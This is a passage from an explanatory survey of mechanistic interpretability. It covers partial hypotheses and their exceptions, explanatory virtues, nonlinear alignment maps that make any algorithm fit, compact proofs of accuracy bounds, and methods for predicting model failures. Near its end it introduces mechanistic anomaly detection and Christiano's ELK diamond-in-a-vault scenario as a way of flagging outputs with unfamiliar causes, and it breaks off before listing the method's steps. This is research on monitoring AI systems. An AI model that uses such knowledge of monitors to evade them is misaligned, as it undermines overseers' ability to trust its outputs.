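The second task was to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". A network could work out the part in brackets and then apply the outer "not", or it could use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, which turns the example into "X or not Y". At layer 10 and a threshold of 1, no single hypothesis covered more than about half of the expressions, but one combination of hypotheses covered 88%. Under this combination, the layer holds the operator in front of X for some expressions, and for others it holds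 the value of X after both that operator and the outer one are applied.

At a threshold of 0.8, every hypothesis for this task, including single hypotheses that contradict one another, covered all 64 expressions. The answer is always true or false, so random answers would match about half of the predictions. This makes 0.8 a low threshold, so the results at 0.9 and above are more informative.

The algorithm uses the same swaps to choose the groups and to score them, so high faithfulness partly results from selection. In a small example that Pîslar and colleagues use to explain the method, the same hypothesis scores 0.29 on all eight inputs and 0.45 on the five that the algorithm assigns to it.

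The score also counts only swaps within a group. If two hypotheses each cover half of the 1,000 inputs, about half of all pairs contain one input from each group, and the score leaves these pairs out. The algorithm also returns each group as a list of inputs, without a rule that describes it. A list is enough when researchers can test all 1,000 inputs, but they can't use it to determine which group a new sentence belongs to.

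### A short rule and a list of exceptions

Suppose a researcher tests the X + Y hypothesis on 500 of the 1,000 sums and finds that it fails on 50. She notices that X is 10 in all 50 failures and none of the successes, so she adds "except when X is 10". A colleague with the same results adds "except for these 50 sums" and lists them. Both hypotheses now fit all 500 results.

They then test the other 500 sums, 50 of which have X equal to 10. If the network treats these 50 as it did the first 50, her version excludes them and is right about the remaining 450. His list contains none of the new sums, so his version covers all 500 and is wrong about 50, the same 10% failure rate as before he added any exceptions.

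The difference also shows up in the length of the two repairs, before anyone runs the second test. There are 30 rules of the form "this number has this value", so specifying one takes $\log_2 30 \approx 5$ bits. Specifying which 50 of 500 sums are exceptions takes

$$\log_2 \binom{500}{50} \approx 230 \text{ bits}$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a way to weigh this cost against the improvement in fit. They draw on the philosophy of science to list properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which they call explanatory virtues. One of them comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit awkward data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation $E$ as hard to vary if small changes to it can't increase

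$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, and $k(E)$ is its complexity. In the example, the data are which of the first 500 sums failed.

| Version of the hypothesis | $\log_2$ Acc | Added length (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on a random 10% of sums | −234 | 0 | −234 |
| Fails on the 50 listed sums | 0 | 230 | −230 |
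| Fails when X is 10 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The list gains almost nothing, because it takes about as many bits to write down as it saves. The rule gains a great deal.

The description length of a rule should include the search for it. A researcher who tried 1,000 rules before finding one that fits should add about 10 bits. The extra bits hardly matter with 50 failures, but listing two failures out of 500 takes only about 17 bits, so a rule found in this way saves just 7. Rules that researchers find by reading a handful of extreme prompts, such as the rule about kisses and necklaces, therefore need a test on new prompts.

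These figures depend on the language the researcher writes the rules in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They accept that interpretability has no settled measure of simplicity. The first is a poor guide here because it is unclear whether a list of 50 sums counts as one exception or 50. Strength, as Pîslar and colleagues define it, doesn't measure simplicity, because it depends on the number of inputs in each group and not on the length of the description needed to separate the groups.

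### A reason for the boundary

A short rule can still be arbitrary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler, who calls an added assumption $H$ ad hoc if it accounts for the awkward data but neither the original explanation $E$ nor background knowledge $B$ supports it. They measure this as

$$P(H) - P(H \mid E, B)$$

A higher value means a more ad hoc assumption. These probabilities are hard to estimate for a neural network, but the practical question behind them is whether someone who knew how the mechanism works would have expected an exception here.

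A researcher might explain the exception "except when X is 10" by pointing out that 10 is the only one of the ten numbers written with two digits, so the network may represent it differently. If so, the hypothesis should also fail when Y is 10. In the example it doesn't, so the researcher has to find a better reason or present the rule as an unexplained pattern.

The best conditions follow from the mechanism. The equation for the Pizza algorithm can be used to work out which pairs of numbers a single circle will get wrong, without first looking at the errors. The list-retrieval mixture nearly meets this standard, since its positional signal is measurably less precise in the middle of a list.

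Sometimes it is better to leave an exception out of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares objects and follows a simple algorithm perfectly except on one pair. The two objects in that pair differ, but they put the network into the state it normally enters when objects match, and it gives the wrong answer. A second algorithm that includes this exception fits the network exactly, so strictly speaking it is the one the network implements. But under the second algorithm, the network has made no mistake. The simpler one lets researchers say that the network misrepresented the two objects as the same, which helps explain the wrong answer.

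This argument depends on good evidence that the simple algorithm is right elsewhere, because otherwise a researcher could dismiss any failure as the network's mistake. The report still has to include the exception, because anyone who relies on the network needs to know about it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi value unification, the ability of one explanation to account for many observations together. A combined hypothesis that gives each group of inputs its own algorithm has less of it than a hypothesis with one algorithm for all of them, even when its conditions are short and well motivated.

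### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

Researchers can rescue a hypothesis by adding exceptions, or by keeping every input and allowing more complicated ways of locating P inside the network. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of an interchange intervention would allow any reversible transformation, however complicated.

With that freedom, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this, assuming that there are at most countably many inputs, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. Roughly, if a layer still distinguishes all the inputs, the transformation can identify the input and carry out the algorithm itself.

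They also trained such transformations on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm for IOI had one intermediate value, the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible enough transformation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps, but accuracy with the most flexible transformation was almost perfect from the start. Accuracy with linear transformations rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

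Researchers who allow only linear transformations may miss values that a network stores in a non-linear way, but if they allow any transformation, a perfect score is uninformative. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose a point in between.

New inputs help only if they differ from the old ones in the right way. The perfect scores came from test prompts that were not used to train the transformation. When Sutter and colleagues also made sure that no name appeared in both the training and test prompts, accuracy on the test prompts was low, apparently because the transformation had memorized facts about particular names.

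Even a transformation slightly more flexible than a rotation can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. One hypothesis is that the model stores whether the final digits add up to 10 or more and so require carrying a one. If so, replacing this value for 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a value. When the researchers also allowed a linear transformation of two of the rotated coordinates, the swaps worked well on held-out sums.

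But removing those two dimensions from the layer only reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The transformation had joined two directions that the model doesn't normally connect, one that separates sums that carry from sums that don't and one that shifts the answer by ten. The small drop isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated. The same method's success with false hypotheses is stronger evidence. It could make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten, and in Pythia-1B it could make a subject's gender determine whether the verb was singular or plural.

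With little extra work, researchers can run the same search for an algorithm they know to be false, and on a network with random weights. If those searches score nearly as well as the real one, the score is not evidence for the hypothesis. Pîslar and colleagues used only rotations, which are safer than more flexible transformations, but *Parasite Features* proves that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

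### What a paper should report

To use a partial hypothesis, a reader needs to know its scope, its exceptions, how much it leaves unexplained, and which tests the researchers ran, including those it failed. For the IOI circuit, a short version might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | GPT-2 small, on sentences from 15 templates with single-token names |
| Exceptions | Sentences that repeat both names, because the circuit has no connection from a second "Mary"; most sentences that the model gets wrong, partly because the circuit omits an influence of the object |
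| Remainder | 13% of the average logit difference under mean ablation; the role of the MLP layers |
| Tests | Faithfulness, minimality and completeness; a greedy search found sets of heads for which completeness failed badly |

Researchers should score the explanation separately on the exceptions, for example by measuring its agreement with the model on the model's errors. They should also report the share of inputs the hypothesis doesn't cover and the share of the effect it doesn't explain. If they chose the conditions after seeing the results, they should report how many they tried and how the final ones performed on new inputs.

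Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, would add the assumptions that connect the tests to the conclusion. They propose that a paper should:

- state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim
- name the strategy that supports the claim
- list the assumptions in a numbered section
- test at least one core assumption, or specify what result would count against it
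- discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

For the IOI circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every route the model uses to identify the indirect object, and that patching doesn't activate parallel routes.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no section of this kind in any of them. Five of the papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, so they couldn't have seen one in the main text. Lin and Liu also record no attempt at falsification in the original IOI paper, although Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's completeness and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. A paper can therefore test an important assumption without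 having such a section.

Lin and Liu respond to three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They reply that the requirement applies only to papers that use causal language, but authors could avoid it by dropping the word "cause" and still expect readers to draw causal conclusions. The second objection is that formal disclosure is premature, and they reply that researchers would only have to state what their methods already assume. The third, that authors will fill the new section with boilerplate, is the hardest to answer. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers should look for real assumptions and possible refutations, but this requires reviewers with the time and knowledge to recognize them. A failed test on a named group of inputs is harder to fake than a list of assumptions, and other researchers can try to reproduce it.

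## What can be proved from a partial explanation

Even if a circuit does well when researchers ablate everything outside it, the unexplained parts could still change the answer on some untested input. Researchers can rule this out by assuming that those parts push the output as far toward a wrong answer as the network's weights allow, and counting only the inputs on which the network must still be right.

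Suppose the explained parts put the correct answer 7 logits ahead of every other answer. If the remainder can reduce that lead by at most 5, the network is certain to answer correctly. If the remainder could reduce it by 9, the researchers have to count the input as an error, although the network may well get it right. Over all inputs,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \Pr_x\big[\text{lead}(x) > \text{harm}(x)\big]$$

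where $\text{lead}(x)$ is the lead that the explained parts give the correct answer on input $x$, and $\text{harm}(x)$ is a limit on how far the remainder can reduce it.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. They call the worst-case step "pessimal ablation". Each proof rests on a theorem that a particular calculation, applied to any network of a given design, never returns a number above that network's true accuracy. The researchers then run the calculation on the weights they have. The explanation only guides their choice of calculation, so a wrong explanation can make the bound too low to be informative but never too high.

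### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, so running them all was feasible. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

The network works in two steps:

1. The head attends most to the largest number. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of one, so a number gets about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number one below it.
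2. The head copies what it attends to, which raises that number's logit above the others.

The head gives about 98% of its attention to 50 when the two largest numbers are 50 and 47, but only about 77% when they are 50 and 49.

The copying step fails for numbers up to about 6, where the head can raise another number's logit more than that of the number it copies. The explanation's failing subset is therefore the sequences made up only of numbers from 0 to 6. These $7^4 = 2{,}401$ sequences are about 0.01% of the total. The networks get 0.08% of sequences wrong on average, so most of their errors must be on other sequences.

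Even if researchers count every sequence in this subset as an error, the bound falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. An explanation can fail completely on a group of inputs and still support a strong guarantee, as long as someone can describe the group and calculate its size. Most of the loss in these bounds comes from small effects spread across all the inputs.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

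Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving a bound. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for four of them. The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given what the proof uses from the explanation.

| Method | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
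| Also assume the worst about the smaller numbers | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without a correction for shared terms | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |

The second method takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. For the sequence 17, 5, 42, 30, the method checks sequences such as 17, 17, 42, 30 and 5, 5, 42, 30. If the network answers 42 on all sequences of this kind, it must also answer 42 on the original, because a mixture of 17 and 5 can't interfere with the answer more than the worse of the two does.

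The third method needs 16 times less computation than the second but loses another 25 points. It no longer checks which smaller numbers are in the sequence. In the network studied most closely, what the head copies from a smaller number could typically favour a wrong answer by up to 43 logits if that number had all the attention. The correct answer typically leads by at least 7 logits when the head attends only to the largest number. Attention falls quickly as numbers get further below the largest, so a number one below it can favour a wrong answer by about 13 logits, a number three below by 1.1 and a number four below by 0.3. The shortcut is therefore safe only when the smaller numbers are far enough below the largest, and about 6.9% of sequences in that network contained a number that was too close.

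Researchers also get a weaker bound when they bound two components separately although both depend on the same quantity. Suppose one component contributes $y$ and another contributes $10 - y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The total is always 10. If the researchers take the worst case for each component separately, they use $y = 0$ for the first and $y = 10$ for the second, and can prove only that the total is at least 0. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by moving the average effect of the shared quantity from one component to the other before bounding them. This raised the accuracy they could prove from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

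The second method also worked on longer sequences. For the task of finding the largest of 20 numbers, running the model on every sequence would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof took less than two minutes and gave a bound of 0.884.

### How small errors compound

A proof can become vacuous even when the unexplained part of the network has almost no effect. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, accounts for nearly all of the product. After they removed this and other simple structure, the remainder could change the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. Increasing a number by one changes its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder has little effect.

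Bounding the leftover without multiplying the matrices saves computation. Each matrix has a limit on how much it can stretch a vector. For the four leftover matrices, the limits were about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, which allows two scores to differ by up to 43. A measure of size that takes less computation gave a limit of 2,732.

| How they bounded the leftover | Largest difference between scores | Equivalent change in the number |
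|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best of the cheaper methods | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the four stretching limits | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the cheapest measures of size | 2,732 | 400 |

The numbers only go up to 63, so an error equivalent to 400 would let the head attend to anything. The bound is so high because a worst-case calculation must assume the errors in all four matrices add together. In the real network they mostly cancel, but the researchers had no quick way to prove it.

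Yip and colleagues ran into the same problem when they extended compact proofs to an MLP layer, in the networks that add numbers with the Pizza algorithm. They showed that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. They proved an upper bound on the relative error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Rectangles that are too large partly offset neighbouring ones that are too small, but Yip and colleagues couldn't account for this efficiently.

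Gross and colleagues argue that compact proofs are hard to find because networks are hard to understand. But they also suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't compound. If they are right, a bound can be vacuous even when researchers have understood everything that has a short explanation. One alternative they suggest is a heuristic estimate of what typically happens, which would be easier to obtain than a worst-case proof but would not be a guarantee.

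### Two explanations of group multiplication

Compact proofs can also help compare rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used them in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* to address a dispute about networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it.

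The main example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other. The network has one hidden layer. It takes two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and has to output their combination, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Chughtai and colleagues had explained such networks in 2023 through representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for the two elements combined. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for $x$ and $y$, multiplies them, and gives the highest logit to the element whose matrix matches the product. Their evidence was that each neuron's weights come from the entries of a single irreducible representation, meaning one that doesn't split into smaller ones. They did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

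Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the same kind of network uses cosets. A coset is the set formed by combining every element of a smaller group inside the main one with the same fixed element. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the second place form a coset. For a neuron associated with this coset, the contributions of $x$ and $y$ cancel when their combination is in the coset, so the neuron stays inactive. Otherwise the neuron can become active and favour answers outside the coset. With enough neurons for different cosets, the network could rule out every answer but one.

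Wu and colleagues found both patterns in the weights but considered neither account complete. Many sets of weights fit the coset description, including some that would perform badly. The description also omits the bias, a large constant that the network adds to each logit.

### An account that includes both

In the new account, the matrices of a representation rearrange a small set of vectors. For example, the group of 120 rearrangements has a representation with 4-by-4 matrices whose smallest such set is five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, $b$ and $b'$. Together, these neurons give each candidate answer $z$ the logit

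$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} \big(b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b'\big)\;\text{ReLU}\big[a^\top (b - b')\big]$$

Here $\rho(g)$ is the matrix for element $g$, $x^{-1}$ is the inverse of $x$, $a$ is a fixed vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The minus sign penalizes each pair of similar vectors.

When $z$ is correct, $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$ is the identity, so the matrix leaves $b'$ unchanged. The largest penalties would then come from pairs with $b = b'$, but the ReLU is zero for those pairs. When $z$ is wrong, the matrix maps some of the vectors to different ones, so the ReLU no longer zeroes all of the large penalties. Wu and colleagues prove that, for this representation, the correct answer therefore gets the highest logit.

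The new account explains both earlier observations. The weights come from one representation because that representation's matrices do the rearranging. They are constant on cosets because the group elements that move a given vector to the same place form a coset. Wu and colleagues also prove that if a neuron's weights for one input have both properties, those weights have the form the new account describes. The earlier accounts did not explain how the neurons fit together.

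The new account also explains why the networks learn the group's second irreducible representation with 4-by-4 matrices much less often than the first, a question the earlier work left open. The second representation's smallest set has ten vectors instead of five, so it needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

### When the exceptions are networks

Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a bound by building an idealized version of the network that follows the explanation exactly. They calculated the correct answer's lead in the idealized network and a limit on how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. An input counts towards the bound only if the lead is larger than that limit.

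Under the new account, the first calculation requires only one run of the idealized network. The logits in the formula depend only on $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$, so the correct answer's lead is the same on all 14,400 inputs.

Wu and colleagues tested both accounts on 100 networks trained from different random starting weights. Running every input gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%, in 2.20 seconds per network. The proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. The proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds per network and gave an average lower bound of 50.4%.

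Hardly any of the networks had a bound near the average. The bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 55 of the 100 networks fit the new account. The average bound for those 55 was 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the other 45 networks added almost nothing to the overall average.

Those 45 networks deviate from the account in two ways:

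- In some, the vector $a$ isn't the same for all the neurons that should share it. The logits then no longer depend only on $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$, so one run can't stand in for all the inputs. These networks also have larger weights and perform worse on the training objective, which suggests that training settled on a poorer solution.
- In others, some pairs of vectors have no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the rectangles in the addition networks approximate an area.

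The failing subset here consists of networks, not inputs. Researchers who studied only one network could have found an explanation that fits it on every input and wrongly assumed that it applied to all networks trained on the task. The addition networks also vary. Yip and colleagues found that only 100 of their 151 networks had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron, as their explanation requires. Researchers can check such conditions in a new network's weights to see whether an explanation applies before they rely on it.

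### What a bound is evidence for

A tight bound from a proof that needs little computation is strong evidence for the explanation behind it. The proof saves computation by treating many inputs alike, so it would give a poor bound if the network treated them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Researchers need to consider the two together, because a proof that runs the network on every input can give a tight bound without showing any understanding. Even the proof that gave a bound of 0.953 for finding the largest of four numbers used little of the explanation.

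A vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a different way of translating the informal account into a calculation might give a better bound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions in the proof based on cosets. To be fair to that account, they also trained networks without a bias, but the bounds for those were vacuous too. The observation that weights are constant on cosets still holds for all 100 networks, including those that don't fit the new account.

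Causal interventions have the opposite weakness. Stander and colleagues changed parts of their networks and got results consistent with the networks using cosets. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only smaller group within this group is the trivial one with a single element, so these networks can't work by using cosets. The table shows average accuracy over 128 runs for each task.

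| Change to the network | Rearranging five objects | Adding modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the first input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results go in the same direction for both tasks, so they aren't evidence for cosets in particular. The last change, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, even lowered the prediction error on both tasks, for a general reason. Since $\text{ReLU}(u) = (u + |u|)/2$ and the $u/2$ parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, using $|u|$ instead roughly doubles the useful signal.

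A different intervention result could have refuted the coset account. Researchers can therefore use interventions to rule out explanations and compact proofs to confirm the ones that remain.

### Attempts to reach language models

Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build a proof from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The proof moves through the network one layer at a time. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on the gap between the real activations at layer $l$ and the crosscoder's reconstruction. Then

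$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is a limit on the new error at that layer. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the limit would be 0.01 after one layer and 10.23 after ten.

Interactions between features are one source of new error. The proof models each neuron in an MLP layer using only its strongest feature and assumes worst-case effects from the rest. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder for this model, a neuron's strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the features' total contribution on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%.

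With these crosscoders, the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The study gives an explicit formula for the interaction error in MLP layers, but one still has to be derived for attention and normalization.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of guarantee, mainly for GPT-2. They start from one sentence and consider a region $\mathcal{H}$ of activations at one layer, which includes those produced by altered versions of the sentence. They then use software for verifying neural networks to find a small $\delta$ such that

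$$\lVert h - \text{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

where $\text{SAE}(h)$ is a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of $h$, and the norm is the largest error in any coordinate. They prove similar bounds for transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer instead of reconstructing activations. These guarantees cover every point in the region, but they don't bound the model's accuracy or apply to unrelated sentences.

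The typical proved limit for the autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1, and the limits grew in later layers. The largest errors that Ladner and Althoff found by searching for bad cases also grew, so the increase was not just an effect of pessimistic proofs. When they retrained the layer 6 autoencoder to reduce the error across whole regions, the proved limit fell by about 90%.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a stable interpretation. Of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three remained among the strongest throughout the region. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym.

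Extending the guarantee to the whole model would require showing that every possible output of one layer lies inside the region verified for the next. The verified regions are still too small for this. At layer 6, for example, the region would have to be about five times as large, and tight bounds are harder to prove over larger regions.

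## Recognising inputs that an explanation does not cover

Anyone who relies on a partial explanation has to decide whether it applies to each new input. One approach is to use the mechanism to predict which inputs the model will get wrong. Another, mechanistic anomaly detection, flags inputs on which the model's behaviour has a different cause from the one it has on trusted inputs.

### Predicting mistakes from a bracket-counting circuit

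In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task after they mean-ablated the rest of the model. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

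In one task, the model has to close a Python list with "]" if the list is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

1. A detector is active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's activity over all the tokens so far.
3. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and favours "]]" only when the average is higher.

The average is roughly the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens, so it depends on more than the depth of the list. The invented numbers below, with a threshold of 0.15, show two ways this can go wrong.

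| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with "]]", and long nested lists made it answer "]". The complete model also made the second mistake, which closely tracked the fall in the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

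A tester who knew nothing about the circuit might also have tried very long lists, so the match between the mistakes and the averaged signal is better evidence for the explanation than the mistakes alone. The result for dense models suggests that they also average over the context, but they could fail on long lists for another reason.

The method takes a lot of labour and computation. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

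### Checking whether an answer came from the known variable

Researchers can also check new inputs one at a time. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct had answered correctly, without looking at the right answer. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions:

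1. Find where the model stores an intermediate value of the algorithm, using distributed alignment search.
2. Run the model on the new input and copy that value.
3. Insert it into runs on several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Count how often those runs now give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the value is whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt. If the model answered a new prompt with the second name, inserting the value from that prompt into the model's runs on other prompts should make it choose their second names. If it doesn't, the original answer probably came from a different mechanism, and the method predicts that the answer is wrong. When researchers infer the expected value from the model's own answer, the method can miss a wrong answer that the model reached by computing the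 wrong value and then using it as usual.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with two baselines. The first was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave its answer. The second was a linear classifier trained to separate right from wrong answers using the activations at the last prompt token. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

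On familiar IOI prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.999, confidence 0.935 and the classifier 0.822. The classifier did better on questions about whether a price falls within a range, scoring 0.955 against 0.907. Huang and colleagues then changed details that shouldn't affect the right answer, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. The table shows five of the ten changes, with the best version of the confidence score for each.

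| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
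| Following an instruction, increased length | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. The classifier's score fell to 0.444, worse than guessing, when the IOI templates were reworded. It had apparently learned features that correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts but do not cause them.

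The advantage depends on how much researchers know about the task. The score of 0.856 for prices came from a version that extracts the yes-or-no answer from the model's text. A general version that used only the first few tokens scored 0.624, no better than confidence. The multiple-choice questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and researchers know little about the mechanism beyond how the model handles the format. On the unaltered questions, confidence scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

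High interchange intervention accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a value will predict whether the model answers correctly. Some values in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when its answer is wrong.

These tests used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes errors easier to pick out than in normal use. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time, and a method flags 90% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers. Only about 16% of the flagged answers would be errors.

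### A feature that predicted failure but did not cause it

A signal can predict failure without being part of the mechanism. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (May 2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active when it failed. The model answered 79.7% of the prompts correctly, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, partly because it had to produce the right name rather than just prefer it to the other name. In some of the failures, the model may therefore have produced another word, such as "the", instead of a name.

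Of 24,576 features in layer 8, the one most strongly associated with failure had the label "cryptographic keys". It barely activated unless the object in the prompt was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

| What the predictor used | AUC for predicting failure |
|---|---|
| The "cryptographic keys" feature | 0.839 |
| The 100 features most associated with failure | 0.927 |
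| The residual stream, without the autoencoder | 0.929 |

A simple search for the phrase "the keys" would do as well as the single feature. The phrase appears in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, which gives an AUC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{42}{61} - \tfrac{3}{239}\right) \approx 0.838$$

When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature from the residual stream, accuracy on "the keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of recovering. They then repeated the study with five sets of prompts, including the original. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but this feature was the strongest predictor in only one of the five sets. The failing subset is therefore real, but its cause is unknown. It could lie in an earlier layer or in several features together, because the removal test covered only one feature in one layer.

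### Explaining trusted behaviour and flagging the rest

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require researchers to know in advance how a model might fail. Paul Christiano proposed it in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show, and people want to know whether the diamond will really be there or will only appear to be. The method has four steps:

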